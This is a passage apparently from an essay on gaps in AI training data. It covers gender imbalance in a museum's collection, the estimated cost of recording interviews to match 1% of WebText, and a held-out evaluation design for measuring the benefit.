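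The museum's own collection was already uneven. Men made 71% of the works in the wider sample for which the researchers could infer the artist's gender. The researchers could not infer it for 41% of the sample, often because the museum did not know who had made the object, so they left those works out of the test. Some of them may be by women whose names nobody recorded. Training on a museum's carefully chosen images would therefore not be enough to represent women equally.

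Collecting missing material need not be very expensive. Matching 1% of WebText would take 8,000 hours of interviews, which would cost about $400,000 if the interviewer and speaker were each paid $25 an hour. Travel, transcription and finding the speakers would cost extra. Automatic transcription would save money, as it did for the Common Pile, but it may be least accurate for the dialects that collectors especially want to record.

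Showing a benefit that developers will pay for is harder. Adding these interviews might not change the usual benchmark scores, even if the model became much better at understanding the people interviewed. To measure that improvement, researchers would need to hold back some of the recordings, train matched models with and without the rest, and test both on the held-back recordings.
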